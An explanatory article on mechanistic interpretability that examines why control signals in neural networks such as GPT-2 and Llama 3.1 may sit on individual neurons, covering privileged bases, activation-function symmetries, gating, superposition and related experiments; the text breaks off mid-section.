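# Why control signals in neural networks often sit on individual neurons: privileged bases, gating and shared readers

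## What are a neuron, a privileged basis and a control signal?

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of the internal steps by which a trained neural network computes its output. Much of the field's work concerns large language models, which predict the next piece of a text from the pieces before it. These models hold their intermediate results in long lists of numbers, and researchers disagree about the right unit for describing them. *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations* (de Varda, D'Elia and colleagues, 2026) traces two traditions. Researchers in one look for single numbers, or neurons, that respond to something recognisable, such as grammatical number, sentiment or the language of a passage. Researchers in the other look for patterns across many neurons, such as one that separates true statements from false ones.

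Some of the neurons that researchers can interpret individually behave like switches. For example, a single neuron's activity can correlate with a change in the output's language, while the knowledge in that output seems to be spread across thousands of other neurons. It is not obvious why the switches should be easier to interpret, and the usual explanation depends on a few terms that need exact definitions.

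### One layer of GPT-2 Small

GPT-2 Small is a language model that OpenAI released in 2019. Researchers still use it because it is tiny by present standards and they can examine every part of it. For each token (a word or part of a word), the model keeps a running vector of 768 numbers called the residual stream. The model has 12 blocks, each containing attention heads, which move information between tokens, and an MLP layer, which works on one token at a time. Each attention head and MLP layer reads the vector, computes something from it and adds the result back. *Activation Transport Operators* (Szablewski and Masiak, 2025) describes the stream as a channel of linear reads and writes between nonlinear computations. A linear operation only multiplies by fixed weights and adds, so doubling the input doubles the output.

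The MLP layer maps the 768 numbers to 3,072 neurons and then maps those back to 768. Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, give the formula:

MLP(x) = W_out σ(W_in x + b_in) + b_out

The input x is the residual vector after a rescaling step that controls its size. W_in is a table of learned weights with 3,072 rows and 768 columns, and b_in is a list of 3,072 learned offsets, or biases. The activation function σ is nonlinear and elementwise, meaning that it acts on each of the 3,072 numbers separately. GPT-2 uses GELU, which multiplies a number z by the probability that a standard normal random draw falls below z. GELU leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged (3 becomes about 2.996) and brings large negative numbers close to zero (−3 becomes about −0.004). ReLU, a simpler related function, sets every negative number to zero and leaves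 the rest unchanged. W_out, with 768 rows and 3,072 columns, then converts the result back to 768 numbers, the size of the residual stream.

Each neuron has one row of W_in and one column of W_out. The row is the neuron's read direction. The layer takes the dot product of x and the row, multiplying matching entries and adding up the products, which measures how far x points along that direction. The column is the neuron's write direction, and the neuron's activation sets how much of that column the layer adds to the residual stream. The layer's output is the sum of all 3,072 columns, each multiplied by its neuron's activation, plus the constant b_out.

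Suppose the residual stream had two numbers instead of 768, and take a ReLU neuron with read direction (0.6, 0.8), bias −2 and write direction (1, −1). If the input x is (3, 4), the dot product is 1.8 + 3.2 = 5, the bias lowers it to 3, ReLU leaves it unchanged, and the neuron adds (3, −3) to the stream. If x is (4, −3), the dot product is 0, the bias lowers it to −2, ReLU sets it to 0, and the neuron adds nothing. The input changes how much the neuron writes but not the write direction, which is fixed once training ends. A later neuron or attention head whose behaviour depends on what the neuron adds is a reader of that signal.

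### Features as directions

The pair (3, 4) describes an arrow only relative to a choice of axes. A set of axes that can describe every arrow in the space is a basis. If we rotate the axes until the first one lies along the arrow, the arrow's coordinates become (5, 0), but its length and its angle to any other arrow stay the same.

A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, and most researchers in the field treat features as directions. Suppose "the text is French" has the direction (0.6, 0.8) and "the text is formal" has the perpendicular direction (−0.8, 0.6). A text that is French to degree 5 and formal to degree 2 then gives the vector 5 × (0.6, 0.8) + 2 × (−0.8, 0.6) = (1.4, 5.2). The dot product of this vector with the first direction is 5 and with the second is 2, but neither 1.4 nor 5.2 alone shows how French the text is.

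The definition of a feature is less settled than the arithmetic. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) consider three definitions: any function of the input, any property that people can understand, and any property to which a large enough network would reliably devote a neuron. They prefer the third, though they admit that it is slightly circular. It would be more circular when asking which features align with individual neurons, because it already defines features by neurons, so it is safer to define a feature more plainly as a property that the network represents.

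A network can also hold more features than it has dimensions by letting their directions overlap, which is called superposition. Elhage and colleagues trained small networks to compress five features of unequal importance into two numbers and then recover them with a ReLU. When the features were always active, the networks gave the two most important ones perpendicular directions and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, the networks represented four features, as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90%, they represented all five, with directions pointing to the corners of a pentagon.

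Five features arranged in a plane as the spokes of a regular pentagon interfere with one another. Neighbouring spokes are 72 degrees apart, so a feature at strength 1 also registers at about 0.31 on each neighbour and at about −0.81 on each of the other two features. ReLU removes the negative readings, and a small negative bias can remove the 0.31 readings too, though it weakens the true reading a little. The scheme fails if several features are often active together, so it needs sparse features, meaning ones that are mostly absent. Spaces with hundreds of dimensions have far more room, because the number of almost perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the number of dimensions.

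A polysemantic neuron responds to several unrelated features. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety A Review* (Bereska and Gavves, 2024) gives the example of a neuron that fires for pictures of cats and for pictures of cars. Superposition is one cause. If the two numbers under the pentagon were neurons, five features would have to share them, and overlap would be unavoidable. But neurons can also be polysemantic without superposition, so a polysemantic neuron is not proof of it. The French-and-formal example has only two features in two dimensions, yet if its two coordinates were neurons, each would mix Frenchness with formality because the feature directions do not run along the axes.

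### When the axes matter

Elhage and colleagues call a basis privileged when "something about the architecture makes the basis directions special". Their main example of such a feature is an activation function. Their counterexample is word embeddings, the vectors that represent each word at a model's input. Applying any invertible linear transformation to the embeddings and undoing it in the next set of weights changes the coordinates but not the model's outputs. This generally doesn't work across an activation function, because the function acts on each coordinate separately. Elhage and colleagues therefore use "neuron" only for the axes of a privileged basis. By that definition, GPT-2 Small has 3,072 neurons in each MLP layer but none in its residual stream.

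In theory, the residual stream has no privileged basis, because every component reads from it and writes to it through linear maps. But in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023) measured extreme values on particular coordinates in trained models. They tentatively attributed these values to the optimizer, the rule that updates the weights during training. The term "privileged basis" should therefore cover axes that either the architecture or the training treats differently from other directions.

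*Toy Models of Superposition* notes that a privileged basis gives features an incentive to align with the neurons but does not guarantee that they will. In one of its experiments, the networks had ten features, five hidden neurons and a ReLU on those neurons. The researchers trained 1,000 networks at each level of sparsity and kept the best. When every feature was active at least half the time, each of the five neurons served a single feature. When every feature was active only 5% to 8% of the time, the best network packed eight features into the five neurons, and all five were polysemantic. Only the data differed between these cases; the architecture and its privileged basis were the same. The paper acknowledges a weakness in the experiment: the task was to copy the input, for which the hidden ReLU is useless, and a network with biases on its hidden neurons would shift them into the range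 where ReLU does nothing. The experiment therefore shows that alignment can change without a change in the basis, but not how often neurons in a language model align.

*The Spotlight Resonance Method* (2025) separately supports the claim that this incentive exists. Its experiments used activation functions whose favoured directions could be rotated away from the ordinary coordinate axes, and the paper attributes the privileged basis in those networks to the activation function alone.

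An axis can be special without having a single meaning, so polysemanticity does not show that an axis is arbitrary. As de Varda and colleagues point out, a neuron may respond to several things and still favour some particular information more strongly than a random mixture of all the neurons would.

### Control and content

A control signal determines whether or how other computation takes effect, while a content signal carries information, such as a particular fact. If someone asks a model for the capital of France, the signal that determines whether the reply is in English or German is a control signal, because it affects nearly every word but supplies none of the facts. The signal that makes the answer Paris rather than Lyon is a content signal. *Leverage Is Not Reach* (2026) reports a "language router", a single neuron that, within a certain range of activation, produces fluent, on-topic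 text in the target language. The neuron changes the language but not the subject, as one would expect of a control signal.

The distinction depends on what a signal does in the rest of the network, so knowing which inputs make a neuron fire isn't enough to settle it. Gurnee and colleagues found neurons in GPT-2 models that are always active on non-English text. On that evidence alone, such a neuron represents a fact about the input. It carries a control signal only if it steers what later components do. Gurnee and colleagues also distinguish neurons that represent a feature from neurons better understood as carrying out an action, which they compare to motor neurons in animals.

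The distinction between control and content is also a matter of degree. Another of their neurons raises the probability of whole numbers between 1700 and 2050, roughly the numbers that could be years. It narrows the answer to a type of number without selecting a specific one, so it could reasonably be called either control or content. *Darkness Visible* (Balogh, 2026) divides GPT-2 Small's last MLP layer into 27 nameable routing neurons and about 3,040 that hold content. *The Discrete Charm of the MLP* (2026) treats sets of active neurons as selecting a path for a continuous signal.

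The definition does not require a control signal to sit on one neuron or have many readers. If it did, the explanation below would be true by definition.

### The explanation in three parts

An activation function that acts on each neuron separately makes the neurons a privileged basis, meaning a set of special directions, inside an MLP layer. Switching another signal on or off requires a nonlinear operation, and MLP neurons are one of the main places a transformer has one. A signal that many components read keeps a stable direction, because changing that direction would disrupt all of those components at once.

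The formula for the layer shows that an elementwise activation function removes the freedom to rotate the axes. It also shows that gating needs a nonlinearity, because gating a signal in effect multiplies it by another, and doubling both signals quadruples their product, whereas a linear map would only double its output. Neither result implies that a given switch sits on a given neuron. A network could spread the same switch across fifty neurons that each contribute a little, and attention heads have nonlinear steps of their own. The idea that training tends to put the switch on one neuron, or a few, is a hypothesis.

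When several readers share a signal, turning its write direction while their read directions stay fixed will generally change their dot products with it. This doesn't show that training keeps the write direction fixed, since training also adjusts the readers, and they could turn together with the signal. Even a fixed direction need not be an axis, because any direction could serve in a residual stream without a privileged basis.

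## Why does an elementwise activation function single out individual neurons?

Suppose an MLP layer had no activation function. It would multiply its input x by W_in and multiply the result by W_out, so its output, leaving out the biases, would be W_out W_in x. The numbers in the middle, W_in x, seem to have natural coordinates, one for each row of W_in. But take any invertible matrix M, meaning a matrix whose effect another matrix, M⁻¹, undoes. Insert M after W_in and M⁻¹ before W_out:

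W_out M⁻¹ M W_in x = W_out W_in x

The two matrices cancel, so the output for every input is unchanged, but the numbers in the middle change from W_in x to M W_in x. If they carry Frenchness and formality in some combination, we can choose M so that the first number measures Frenchness alone, formality alone, or an even mixture. Brown, Vyas and Bansal (2023), in *On Privileged and Convergent Bases in Neural Network Representations*, discuss a linear network of this kind and conclude that a single neuron in it could represent any feature without changing the function the network computes. We would learn nothing about that function by studying the neurons one at a time, because what each one represents depends on our choice of M.

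### Which changes survive a ReLU

A ReLU between the two matrices separates M from M⁻¹, so in general they no longer cancel. For example, ReLU turns the middle numbers (1, −1) into (1, 0). If we first rotate the pair by 45 degrees anticlockwise, it becomes (1.41, 0), which ReLU leaves unchanged because neither number is negative. Rotating back then gives (1, −1) instead of (1, 0).

No matrix applied after ReLU, including the reverse rotation, can undo the effect of rotating first. For example, the rotation turns (−1, 1) into (−1.41, 0). The only nonzero coordinate is now negative, so ReLU outputs (0, 0). Every matrix sends (0, 0) to itself, so none can recover the (0, 1) that ReLU would have given without the rotation.

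We can make some changes to the inputs before ReLU and undo them afterwards without affecting the result. Applying ReLU directly to (1, −1) gives (1, 0). If we swap the two numbers first, we get (−1, 1), which ReLU turns into (0, 1), and swapping back gives (1, 0). If we triple the first number and double the second, we get (3, −2), which ReLU turns into (3, 0), and dividing by the same factors gives (1, 0). Flipping the signs does not work, because (1, −1) becomes (−1, 1), ReLU turns that into (0, 1), and flipping back gives (0, −1).

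Godfrey, Brown and colleagues (2022), in *On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations*, proved the general statement. They asked which invertible matrices A have a partner B such that

σ(Az) = Bσ(z)

for every list of numbers z. Whenever such a partner exists, we can replace W_in with AW_in, multiply the bias by A as well, replace W_out with W_out B⁻¹, and leave the layer's function as it was.

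The proof depends on showing that A cannot mix neurons. If the new first neuron received a mixture of two old ones, az₁ + bz₂, with a and b both nonzero, the equation would require ReLU(az₁ + bz₂) to equal a fixed weighted sum of ReLU(z₁) and ReLU(z₂). As z₁ increases slightly from 1, the weighted sum changes at a fixed rate, whatever z₂ is, because z₁ and z₂ enter it through separate terms. But ReLU(az₁ + bz₂) changes at rate a if the mixture is positive and at rate 0 if it is negative, and a suitable z₂ can make it either, so no fixed rate matches both. Each new neuron must therefore draw on exactly one old neuron, and since A is invertible, no two new neurons can draw on the same one. This means A can only reorder and rescale the neurons.

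The argument applies to any activation function whose slope varies, which includes nearly every function in use, though the rescaling differs from one function to another.

| Activation function | Changes that the next matrix can compensate for |
|---|---|
| None (a linear layer) | Any invertible matrix |
| ReLU | Reordering, and multiplying a neuron by a positive number |
| Leaky ReLU, which shrinks negative numbers instead of deleting them | The same as for ReLU |
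| GELU | Reordering only |

With GELU, multiplying a neuron's output by a fixed factor can't compensate for rescaling its input, because the function's shape changes with the size of the input. Doubling an input of 1 multiplies the output by about 2.32, while doubling an input of −1 multiplies it by only about 0.29.

For ReLU, Godfrey and colleagues also proved that the surviving changes are exactly those that map the set of half-lines along the positive axes onto itself. Conversely, someone who knew only the surviving changes could work out where the axes were, so the activation function singles out the neurons in a precise sense.

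The theorem gives a yes-or-no result and does not measure how much a network loses by ignoring the axes. A leaky ReLU that multiplies negative numbers by 0.99 has the same short list of surviving changes as ReLU, even though it is almost linear. A trained network may also allow changes that the theorem rules out, because the theorem requires the equation to hold for every possible z. For example, if two ReLU neurons received positive inputs on every text, ReLU would leave both inputs unchanged. The next matrix could then undo any rotation between the two that kept both inputs positive on every text.

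### The same test on the residual stream

Now suppose we rotate the residual stream by a rotation matrix R. We apply R to everything that enters the stream, including the token embeddings and the output of every attention head and MLP layer, and apply R⁻¹ wherever a component reads from it. Because the stream is a sum and rotation is linear, the stream is Rx instead of x at every layer. Applying R⁻¹ then gives each component exactly the input it received before.

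The ReLU neuron in the earlier two-number example had read direction (0.6, 0.8), bias −2 and write direction (1, −1). Given the input (3, 4), it had an activation of 3 and added (3, −3) to the stream. If we rotate the stream so that this input lies along the first axis, the input becomes (5, 0), the read direction (1, 0) and the write direction (−0.2, −1.4). The dot product is still 5, so the activation is still 3. The neuron now adds (−0.6, −4.2), which is the old (3, −3) in the new coordinates. The neuron reads two coordinates of the stream before the rotation and only one after it, and nothing in the architecture makes either description the right one, but its activation is the same in both.

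The rescaling step before each layer narrows the choice of matrix because it divides the vector by a measure of its length, which rotations preserve and most other invertible matrices do not. GPT-2's version also subtracts the average of the 768 numbers and multiplies each number by a learned weight, but these operations are linear, so we can fold them into the neighbouring matrices before rotating. We must also use the same rotation throughout the stream, because its parts are added together. Godfrey and colleagues similarly note that, in their setting, layers joined by residual connections must all undergo the same change. Even so, a rotation in 768 dimensions has 294,528 independent angles, and GPT-2 Small would give the same outputs for any setting of them.

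Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) make the same distinction in *Softmax Linear Units*, and they group the vectors inside attention heads with the residual stream, as having no privileged basis. The derivation covers only what the architecture allows. Trained residual streams can still have extreme coordinates, and researchers have measured them, but the derivation implies that training causes them.

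### Gated layers

Many newer language models use gated MLPs. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, study one such model, Llama 3.1 8B, whose MLP layers have this form:

MLP(x) = W_down (SiLU(W_gate x) ⊙ W_up x)

The symbol ⊙ means multiplying matching entries, and SiLU is a smooth function with nearly the same shape as GELU. Each neuron has two read directions, one in W_gate and one in W_up. Its activation is a gate value multiplied by a second value that has not passed through an activation function.

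W_up x is linear in x, but we can't rotate it freely because it is multiplied entry by entry with the gate values. This multiplication would single out individual neurons even if the gate had no SiLU. For example, if two neurons have gate values 1 and 0, and their entries in W_up x are 2 and 3, the products are (2, 0). If we first rotate the entries of W_up x by 45 degrees, we get (−0.71, 3.54). The gates turn this into (−0.71, 0), and rotating back gives (−0.5, 0.5) instead of (2, 0).

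We can still make two kinds of change. We can reorder the neurons, as long as we reorder all three matrices in the same way. We can also multiply one neuron's row of W_up by any nonzero number and divide its column of W_down by the same number. We can't rescale the gate's row this way, because the output of SiLU, like that of GELU, doesn't scale in proportion to its input.

The number may be negative, so the sign of a gated neuron's activation is partly a matter of convention. Reversing the signs of a neuron's row in W_up and its column in W_down changes an activation of 4 on French text to −4 without changing the model's behavior. The size of an activation is conventional in the same way, so anyone comparing two gated neurons should look at what each adds to the residual stream, not just at their activations. In practice, training removes some of this freedom. Godfrey and colleagues point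 out that weight decay, a common penalty on large weights, reduces the rescaling symmetry because the penalty depends on how a factor is divided between the two matrices.

### Rotating trained networks

The derivation shows which axes a layer's function depends on, but a network could depend on those axes and still spread every feature over hundreds of neurons. Experiments are needed to determine whether trained networks align their features with their neurons, and until recently most of these experiments used image classifiers.

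Rotating a layer and retraining the later layers tests how much a trained network depends on its axes. Godfrey and colleagues tried this in 2022 on a five-layer network that sorted small photographs into ten classes. They changed the inputs to one layer's ReLU, froze the network up to that point and retrained the rest. Random reorderings and positive rescalings reduced accuracy much less than random rotations did. In 2023, Brown and colleagues ran a harsher version on a network that began with 92% accuracy, rotating one layer after another and retraining the remaining layers each time. Retraining could not make up for the rotations, and the error rose about as much as it did when the rotated layers had random, untrained weights.

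Both experiments applied the rotation before the activation function, where it destroys information, as it did with (−1, 1). They confirm that the loss is serious in real networks, but they don't show whether single neurons stand for anything recognisable.

Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) found in *Network Dissection* that individual units detected more distinct concepts than random combinations of units did. The default view at the time, following an earlier study, was that individual units were no more interpretable. They examined a layer of 256 units in a version of AlexNet, an image classifier, that recognised scenes. Each unit applies one learned filter across the whole image. For each unit, they marked the image regions where its activation was in the top 0.5% and compared these with labelled regions of objects, parts, materials, textures and colours. They counted the unit as a detector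 of a concept if the overlap exceeded 4% of the two regions' combined area. When they applied a random rotation to the 256 activations and counted again, the number of distinct concepts with a detector fell by 80%. Partial rotations reduced it by less.

This rotation preserved all the information, since a network that reversed it before the next step would classify every image exactly as before. But it made the information harder to read from individual numbers. A longer version of the paper, *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (2017), also reports a significant drop in a second network.

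However, random directions are a weak baseline. A random direction in 256 dimensions mixes almost all of the units, so the comparison shows only that the axes are better than average. Some well-chosen set of directions might be better still. The experiment also doesn't identify the cause of the axes' advantage, which could be the activation function or something else that acts on each coordinate separately, such as certain training rules.

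### Changing the activation function

To test whether the activation function causes the advantage, researchers have to change the function and see whether the advantage changes too. Godfrey and colleagues repeated the rotation test on ResNet-50, an image classifier with a ReLU on the output of each block, and on a version they trained without that ReLU. They also tested ConvNeXt, a newer design that has no activation function at that point. Rotation reduced the number of interpretable units in the ordinary ResNet-50, made no difference in the modified version, and increased the number in ConvNeXt.

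The two networks without the ReLU had far fewer interpretable units in any basis, so the number had less room to fall when the axes were random. That might explain why it stayed level in the modified ResNet-50, but it would not explain why it rose in ConvNeXt. In ConvNeXt, at least, the ordinary axes had no advantage over random ones.

*The Spotlight Resonance Method* kept the same activation function but rotated the axes along which it acts. The experiments used small autoencoders, which are networks that compress an image and then reconstruct it. After training, a program swept a cone, about 26 degrees from its centre to its edge, through a full circle in the plane of two favoured axes. At each angle, it measured the share of activation vectors inside the cone. If the vectors cluster around the favoured axes, this share rises and falls regularly as the cone passes those axes.

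In an example with 24 neurons, the regular peaks appeared at the favoured axes only after training. They contained around 90% of the test images in some planes but almost none in many others. As a control, the same sweep on a trained network with 10 neurons did not produce the pattern with either random axes or the ordinary coordinate axes.

The design also ruled out some other explanations. No activation function came before the layer under study, so the clusters had to come from the learned weights, not from squashing the layer's values. The training rule and starting weights favoured no particular axes. The study therefore gives the cleanest causal evidence of the group, but it used the smallest networks. Clustering along a neuron's axis also does not show that the neuron has a meaning. The paper does describe neurons that respond to sea and sky, to vehicles and to eyes, but these are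 hand-picked examples, and it notes that other neurons showed no such pattern.

In *Softmax Linear Units* (2022), Elhage and colleagues ran the corresponding experiment on language models. They replaced GELU with SoLU, which multiplies each number by its share in a softmax. A softmax converts a list of numbers into positive shares that add up to 1 and gives the largest numbers most of the total. SoLU therefore shrinks a signal more when it is spread across neurons. For example, the vectors (2, 0, 0, 0) and (1, 1, 1, 1) both have length 2. SoLU turns the first into about (1.42, 0, 0, 0) and the second into (0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25), whose length is only 0.5.

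The researchers trained models of five sizes, from one layer to 64 layers and about 50 billion parameters, with and without SoLU. Some of the researchers then examined 60 neurons from each model without knowing which model a neuron came from. They spent one or two minutes on each neuron and called it interpretable if a single rule explained at least 80% of its strongest activations. SoLU raised the share of interpretable neurons from about 35% to about 60% in models of up to 40 layers, but only from 33% to 42% in the 64-layer model. The researchers did not know why the gain was so much smaller in the largest model.

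So the choice of activation function also affects how readable neurons are in language models, but two details weaken this result. First, SoLU alone made models perform like ones 30% to 50% smaller, so the researchers added a normalisation step after it to recover the performance. They came to suspect that this step let superposition return through small activations. A 16-layer model with the extra step but without SoLU scored about halfway between the standard model and the one with both, so SoLU accounts for only part of the improvement. Second, the researchers later became more pessimistic about their measure, because the evaluators saw only strong activations, and a neuron can have one clear meaning when it is strongly active and several others when it is weakly active.

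### Different runs, different neurons

If the axes are special, one might expect two networks with the same architecture and data to put the same features on their neurons, though perhaps in a different order. Gurnee and colleagues tested this on five GPT-2 models that differed in their random starting weights. They recorded every neuron's activation on 100 million tokens and, for each neuron in one model, found the most strongly correlated neuron in each of the other four. As a baseline, they repeated the search after multiplying the other models' neuron activations by a random matrix that acts approximately as a rotation. The difference between the two correlations, averaged over the four models, measures how much better a neuron matches other neurons than it matches arbitrary directions.

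The researchers called a neuron universal if the difference exceeded 0.5, a threshold they admit has no principled basis. In GPT-2 Medium, 1.23% of neurons passed, though the paper's count of 1,253 out of 98,304 gives 1.27%. The share was 1.26% in Pythia-160M, a small model from another family, and 4.16%, or roughly 1,500 neurons, in GPT-2 Small. Universal neurons tended to have unusually large weights and strongly negative biases, so they were inactive most of the time and occasionally very active, as expected of neurons that respond to one specific thing.

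These small percentages are consistent with the symmetry argument, but they are evidence against the idea that the activation function gives each important feature its own neuron in every run.

Brown and colleagues reached a similar conclusion with image classifiers. They paired the neurons of two independently trained networks as closely as possible and measured the average correlation between them. The correlation hardly changed as they made the networks up to 32 times wider. At all but the smallest width, two trained networks matched less well than two untrained ones. However, in the same paper's retraining experiment, rotating the neurons ruined the network.

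The findings are compatible, because a network can have special axes without a fixed assignment of features to them. The activation function makes individual neurons special within a given network, but it does not determine which feature goes on which neuron, or which features share one. A toy network that packs eight features into five neurons can pair the features in many ways, and the starting weights may determine which pairing it ends up with. Godfrey and colleagues suggested a similar explanation for why the neurons in their networks did not match up across runs. Brown and colleagues found that neurons matched much better between two runs that shared just two frozen early blocks, which suggests that the assignment depends on what a network inherits from its early layers.

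Godfrey and colleagues measured how much of the difference between training runs is just reordering and rescaling of neurons. They joined the early layers of one image classifier to the later layers of another and trained only the connection between them. When the connection could be any linear map, the combined network was nearly as accurate as the originals, which scored about 91%. When it could only reorder and rescale neurons, accuracy fell by less than 10 percentage points at every layer but one. Different runs therefore have more in common neuron by neuron than the low figures for individual matches suggest, but reordering and rescaling don't account for all of the difference, since accuracy was higher when the connection could also mix neurons.

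### Circuits in Llama 3.1

The comparison with random rotations did not show whether a well-chosen set of directions would do better than the neurons. For language models, most researchers assumed it would. They trained sparse autoencoders, separate networks that learn to express a layer's activations as a combination of a few directions from a much larger set. Because these directions are learned and can point anywhere, comparing neurons with them is a much harder test than comparing neurons with random directions.

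Arora and colleagues made the comparison on subject-verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B. After "The secretaries near the cars", the model should give "have" a higher probability than "has". The researchers scored each unit by its estimated effect on that difference, kept the highest-scoring units, set all the others to their average activity, and measured how much of the difference remained. They also did the reverse, setting only the chosen units to their averages to see whether the difference disappeared. A good circuit, in their sense, is a small set of units that passes both tests.

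Circuits made of MLP neurons were about 100 times smaller than circuits made of coordinates of the MLP layers' outputs. An MLP layer's output is its neuron activations multiplied by W_down, so both kinds of circuit describe the same computation, but the architecture privileges only the neuron basis. The neuron circuits were smaller even though each MLP layer in this model has 14,336 neurons and only 4,096 output coordinates. If the relevant information had been spread evenly across the coordinates in both bases, the neuron circuits would have been larger.

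Neurons still did somewhat worse than sparse autoencoders when the researchers scored units with a standard method, which averages a unit's estimated effect over a series of steps between two inputs. With a different method, which replaces each nonlinear operation with a linear approximation before estimating effects, about 200 neurons were enough for nearly perfect results on both tests, making the circuits as sparse as those from the autoencoders. This count treats the same neuron at two positions in the sentence as two units. The scoring method affected only which units were chosen, since the final tests ran on the original model. Results for two Gemma 2 models, with 2 billion and 9 billion parameters, were broadly similar.

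This undercuts the assumption that neurons are too entangled to serve as units of analysis in a language model. But the claim is only about how few neurons a behaviour needs. A neuron in a 200-neuron circuit for subject-verb agreement may still do several unrelated things on other texts. Subject-verb agreement is also a narrow task, since it only requires choosing between two grammatical forms.

The cause is also less certain than the effect. Arora and colleagues hypothesize that the elementwise nonlinearity causes the difference between neurons and output coordinates. Testing this would require training language models with different activation functions and comparing the sizes of their circuits. The SoLU experiment did change the activation function, but it measured how readable the neurons were at a glance rather than circuit size.

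## Why would a switch get its own neuron when a fact does not?

An elementwise activation function makes neurons a privileged basis for every signal in an MLP layer, whether the signal selects a language or recalls a capital city. This alone can't explain why switches would be easier than facts to find on single neurons. The explanation has to come from how control differs from content. A control signal changes what happens to other signals, which a linear map cannot do, and an error in it can damage everything it controls.

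### A gate needs a nonlinearity

Suppose a layer receives content v and a control value c, and should output v when c = 1 and zero when c = 0. If the layer is linear apart from a constant, its output is Av + Bc + d, where A, B and d are fixed. Replacing v with v′ then changes the output by A(v′ − v), whatever the value of c. So c can shift the output but can't determine whether v affects it. Adding more linear layers doesn't help, because together they are equivalent to a single linear layer.

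One ReLU is enough:

ReLU(v − 2(1 − c))

If v = (0.8, 0.3) and c = 1, the formula subtracts nothing and the output is (0.8, 0.3). If c = 0, it subtracts 2 from each number, giving (−1.2, −1.7), and ReLU turns both into 0. This gate works for content between 0 and 2. To pass negative numbers too, the network would need extra neurons that take −v as input.

In an MLP layer, the gate takes two neurons, one for each content number. The first neuron's read direction has weight 1 on the first content number and weight 2 on the control signal c, and its bias is −2. ReLU acts only on that weighted sum, so the layer can make content depend on control only along its neurons' read directions.

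The control value c is a direction in the residual stream, not a neuron in this layer. Some earlier component wrote it, and both neurons read it. "Switch" could therefore mean whatever writes c or the neurons that block the content. The blocking neurons need a nonlinearity, but c could have come from one neuron, fifty neurons or an attention head.

### The cost of an error in the control signal

Suppose noise lowers c from 1 to 0.8. The gate now subtracts 0.4 from every content number, so (0.8, 0.3) becomes (0.4, 0). If the gate controlled a thousand numbers, it would lower each by 0.4, or to 0 if the number was smaller than that. The same error in a content number does much less harm because it affects only that number. If the first number falls from 0.8 to 0.6, the output is (0.6, 0.3).

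Two ReLU neurons can repair c before the gate uses it:

5·ReLU(c − 0.4) − 5·ReLU(c − 0.6)

At c = 0.8, this gives 5 × 0.4 − 5 × 0.2 = 1. At c = 0.2, both terms are 0. Any value up to 0.4 becomes 0, any value from 0.6 upwards becomes 1, and in between the output rises steeply in a straight line. This can repair some errors that superposition produces. For example, the formula would set the readings of 0.31 between neighbouring features in the pentagon to 0. Since an MLP layer adds to the residual stream instead of replacing it, the layer would have to write the repaired value along a new direction, or write only the correction.

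The same repair would ruin graded content, because it would turn (0.8, 0.3) into (1, 0). It would work for a fact that is simply relevant or irrelevant, but it would take two neurons per fact. Those two neurons protect every reader of the signal they repair, so they are more useful on a switch with a thousand readers than on a fact with one.

This is a reason for a network to devote neurons to a control signal, but not to use exactly one. The repair itself requires two neurons with the same read direction. Because errors in the signal do harm, spreading it across many neurons can even be better. If fifty neurons each supplied an independent estimate of c with a typical error of 0.2, their average would have a typical error of about 0.03.

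### Which features get a dimension to themselves

A network with more features than dimensions has to decide which features share. Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues (2022), in *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks*, measure sharing by a feature's capacity, the fraction of a dimension that it takes up:

C_i = (W_i · W_i)² / Σ_j (W_i · W_j)²

W_i is the vector that represents feature i, and the sum includes every feature, including i. A feature perpendicular to all the others has a capacity of 1. Two features that point in opposite directions have a capacity of 1/2 each. In the pentagon, each feature has a capacity of 1 / (1 + 2 × 0.31² + 2 × 0.81²), or about 0.4, so the five features together use up the two available dimensions. The features' total capacity cannot exceed the number of dimensions.

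The best allocation gives each small increase in capacity to the feature for which it reduces the network's loss most. Features that share dimensions therefore all end up with the same marginal benefit. A feature gets a whole dimension if its marginal benefit is still above that shared level at a capacity of 1, and it gets no capacity if its marginal benefit is below that level even at 0.

Scherlis and colleagues derived exact conditions for a small model. The network has D neurons that square their inputs, and there are more than D features. The correct answer is a weighted sum of the squared features, Σ v_i x_i², where v_i is the importance of feature i. The features are independent, and each has mean 0, variance 1 and the same kurtosis k. Kurtosis here is the average of a feature's fourth power, which is large if the feature is usually near zero and occasionally far from it.

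If k is at most 3, the D most important features get one dimension each, and the network ignores the others. If k is above 3, the allocation depends on a threshold λ, set so that the capacities add up to D. Features with importance of at least λ get a full dimension each, those with importance at or below 2λ/(k − 1) get none, and those in between share dimensions.

Suppose each feature is active with probability p. When active, its value is drawn uniformly from a range centered on zero, and otherwise it is zero. Its kurtosis k is then 1.8/p, so sharing becomes possible when features are active less than 60% of the time. At 5%, k is 36, and features share when their importance is between about 6% and 100% of λ.

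A feature's frequency also affects its importance. If one feature takes the same values as another but a tenth as often, it has a tenth of the variance. Rescaling it to a variance of 1, as the model requires, cuts its importance to a tenth. Features are therefore most likely to get their own dimensions if they are frequent and matter a lot when present. Scherlis and colleagues found the same general pattern in simulations that replaced squaring with ReLU and GELU.

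The theory explains why a switch might get its own dimension, but we need a further argument to explain why that dimension would lie along a single neuron. Rotating all the feature vectors together leaves every dot product, and so every capacity, unchanged. In the squaring model it also leaves the output unchanged, because the network adds the squares with equal weights and the sum is the squared length of a vector. A feature with a capacity of 1 could therefore lie along one neuron or be spread evenly over all D of them.

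### When a variable lines up with a neuron

*Range, not Independence, Drives Modularity in Biologically Inspired Representations* (Dorrell, Hsu and colleagues, 2024) gives such an argument under strict conditions. A network encodes several variables, called sources, as neuron activations and then decodes them. Both steps are linear apart from added constants. The network must have more neurons than sources, decode the sources perfectly, and have no negative activations. The theorem concerns the network that meets these conditions with the lowest energy, defined as the average squared activation plus a penalty on squared weights.

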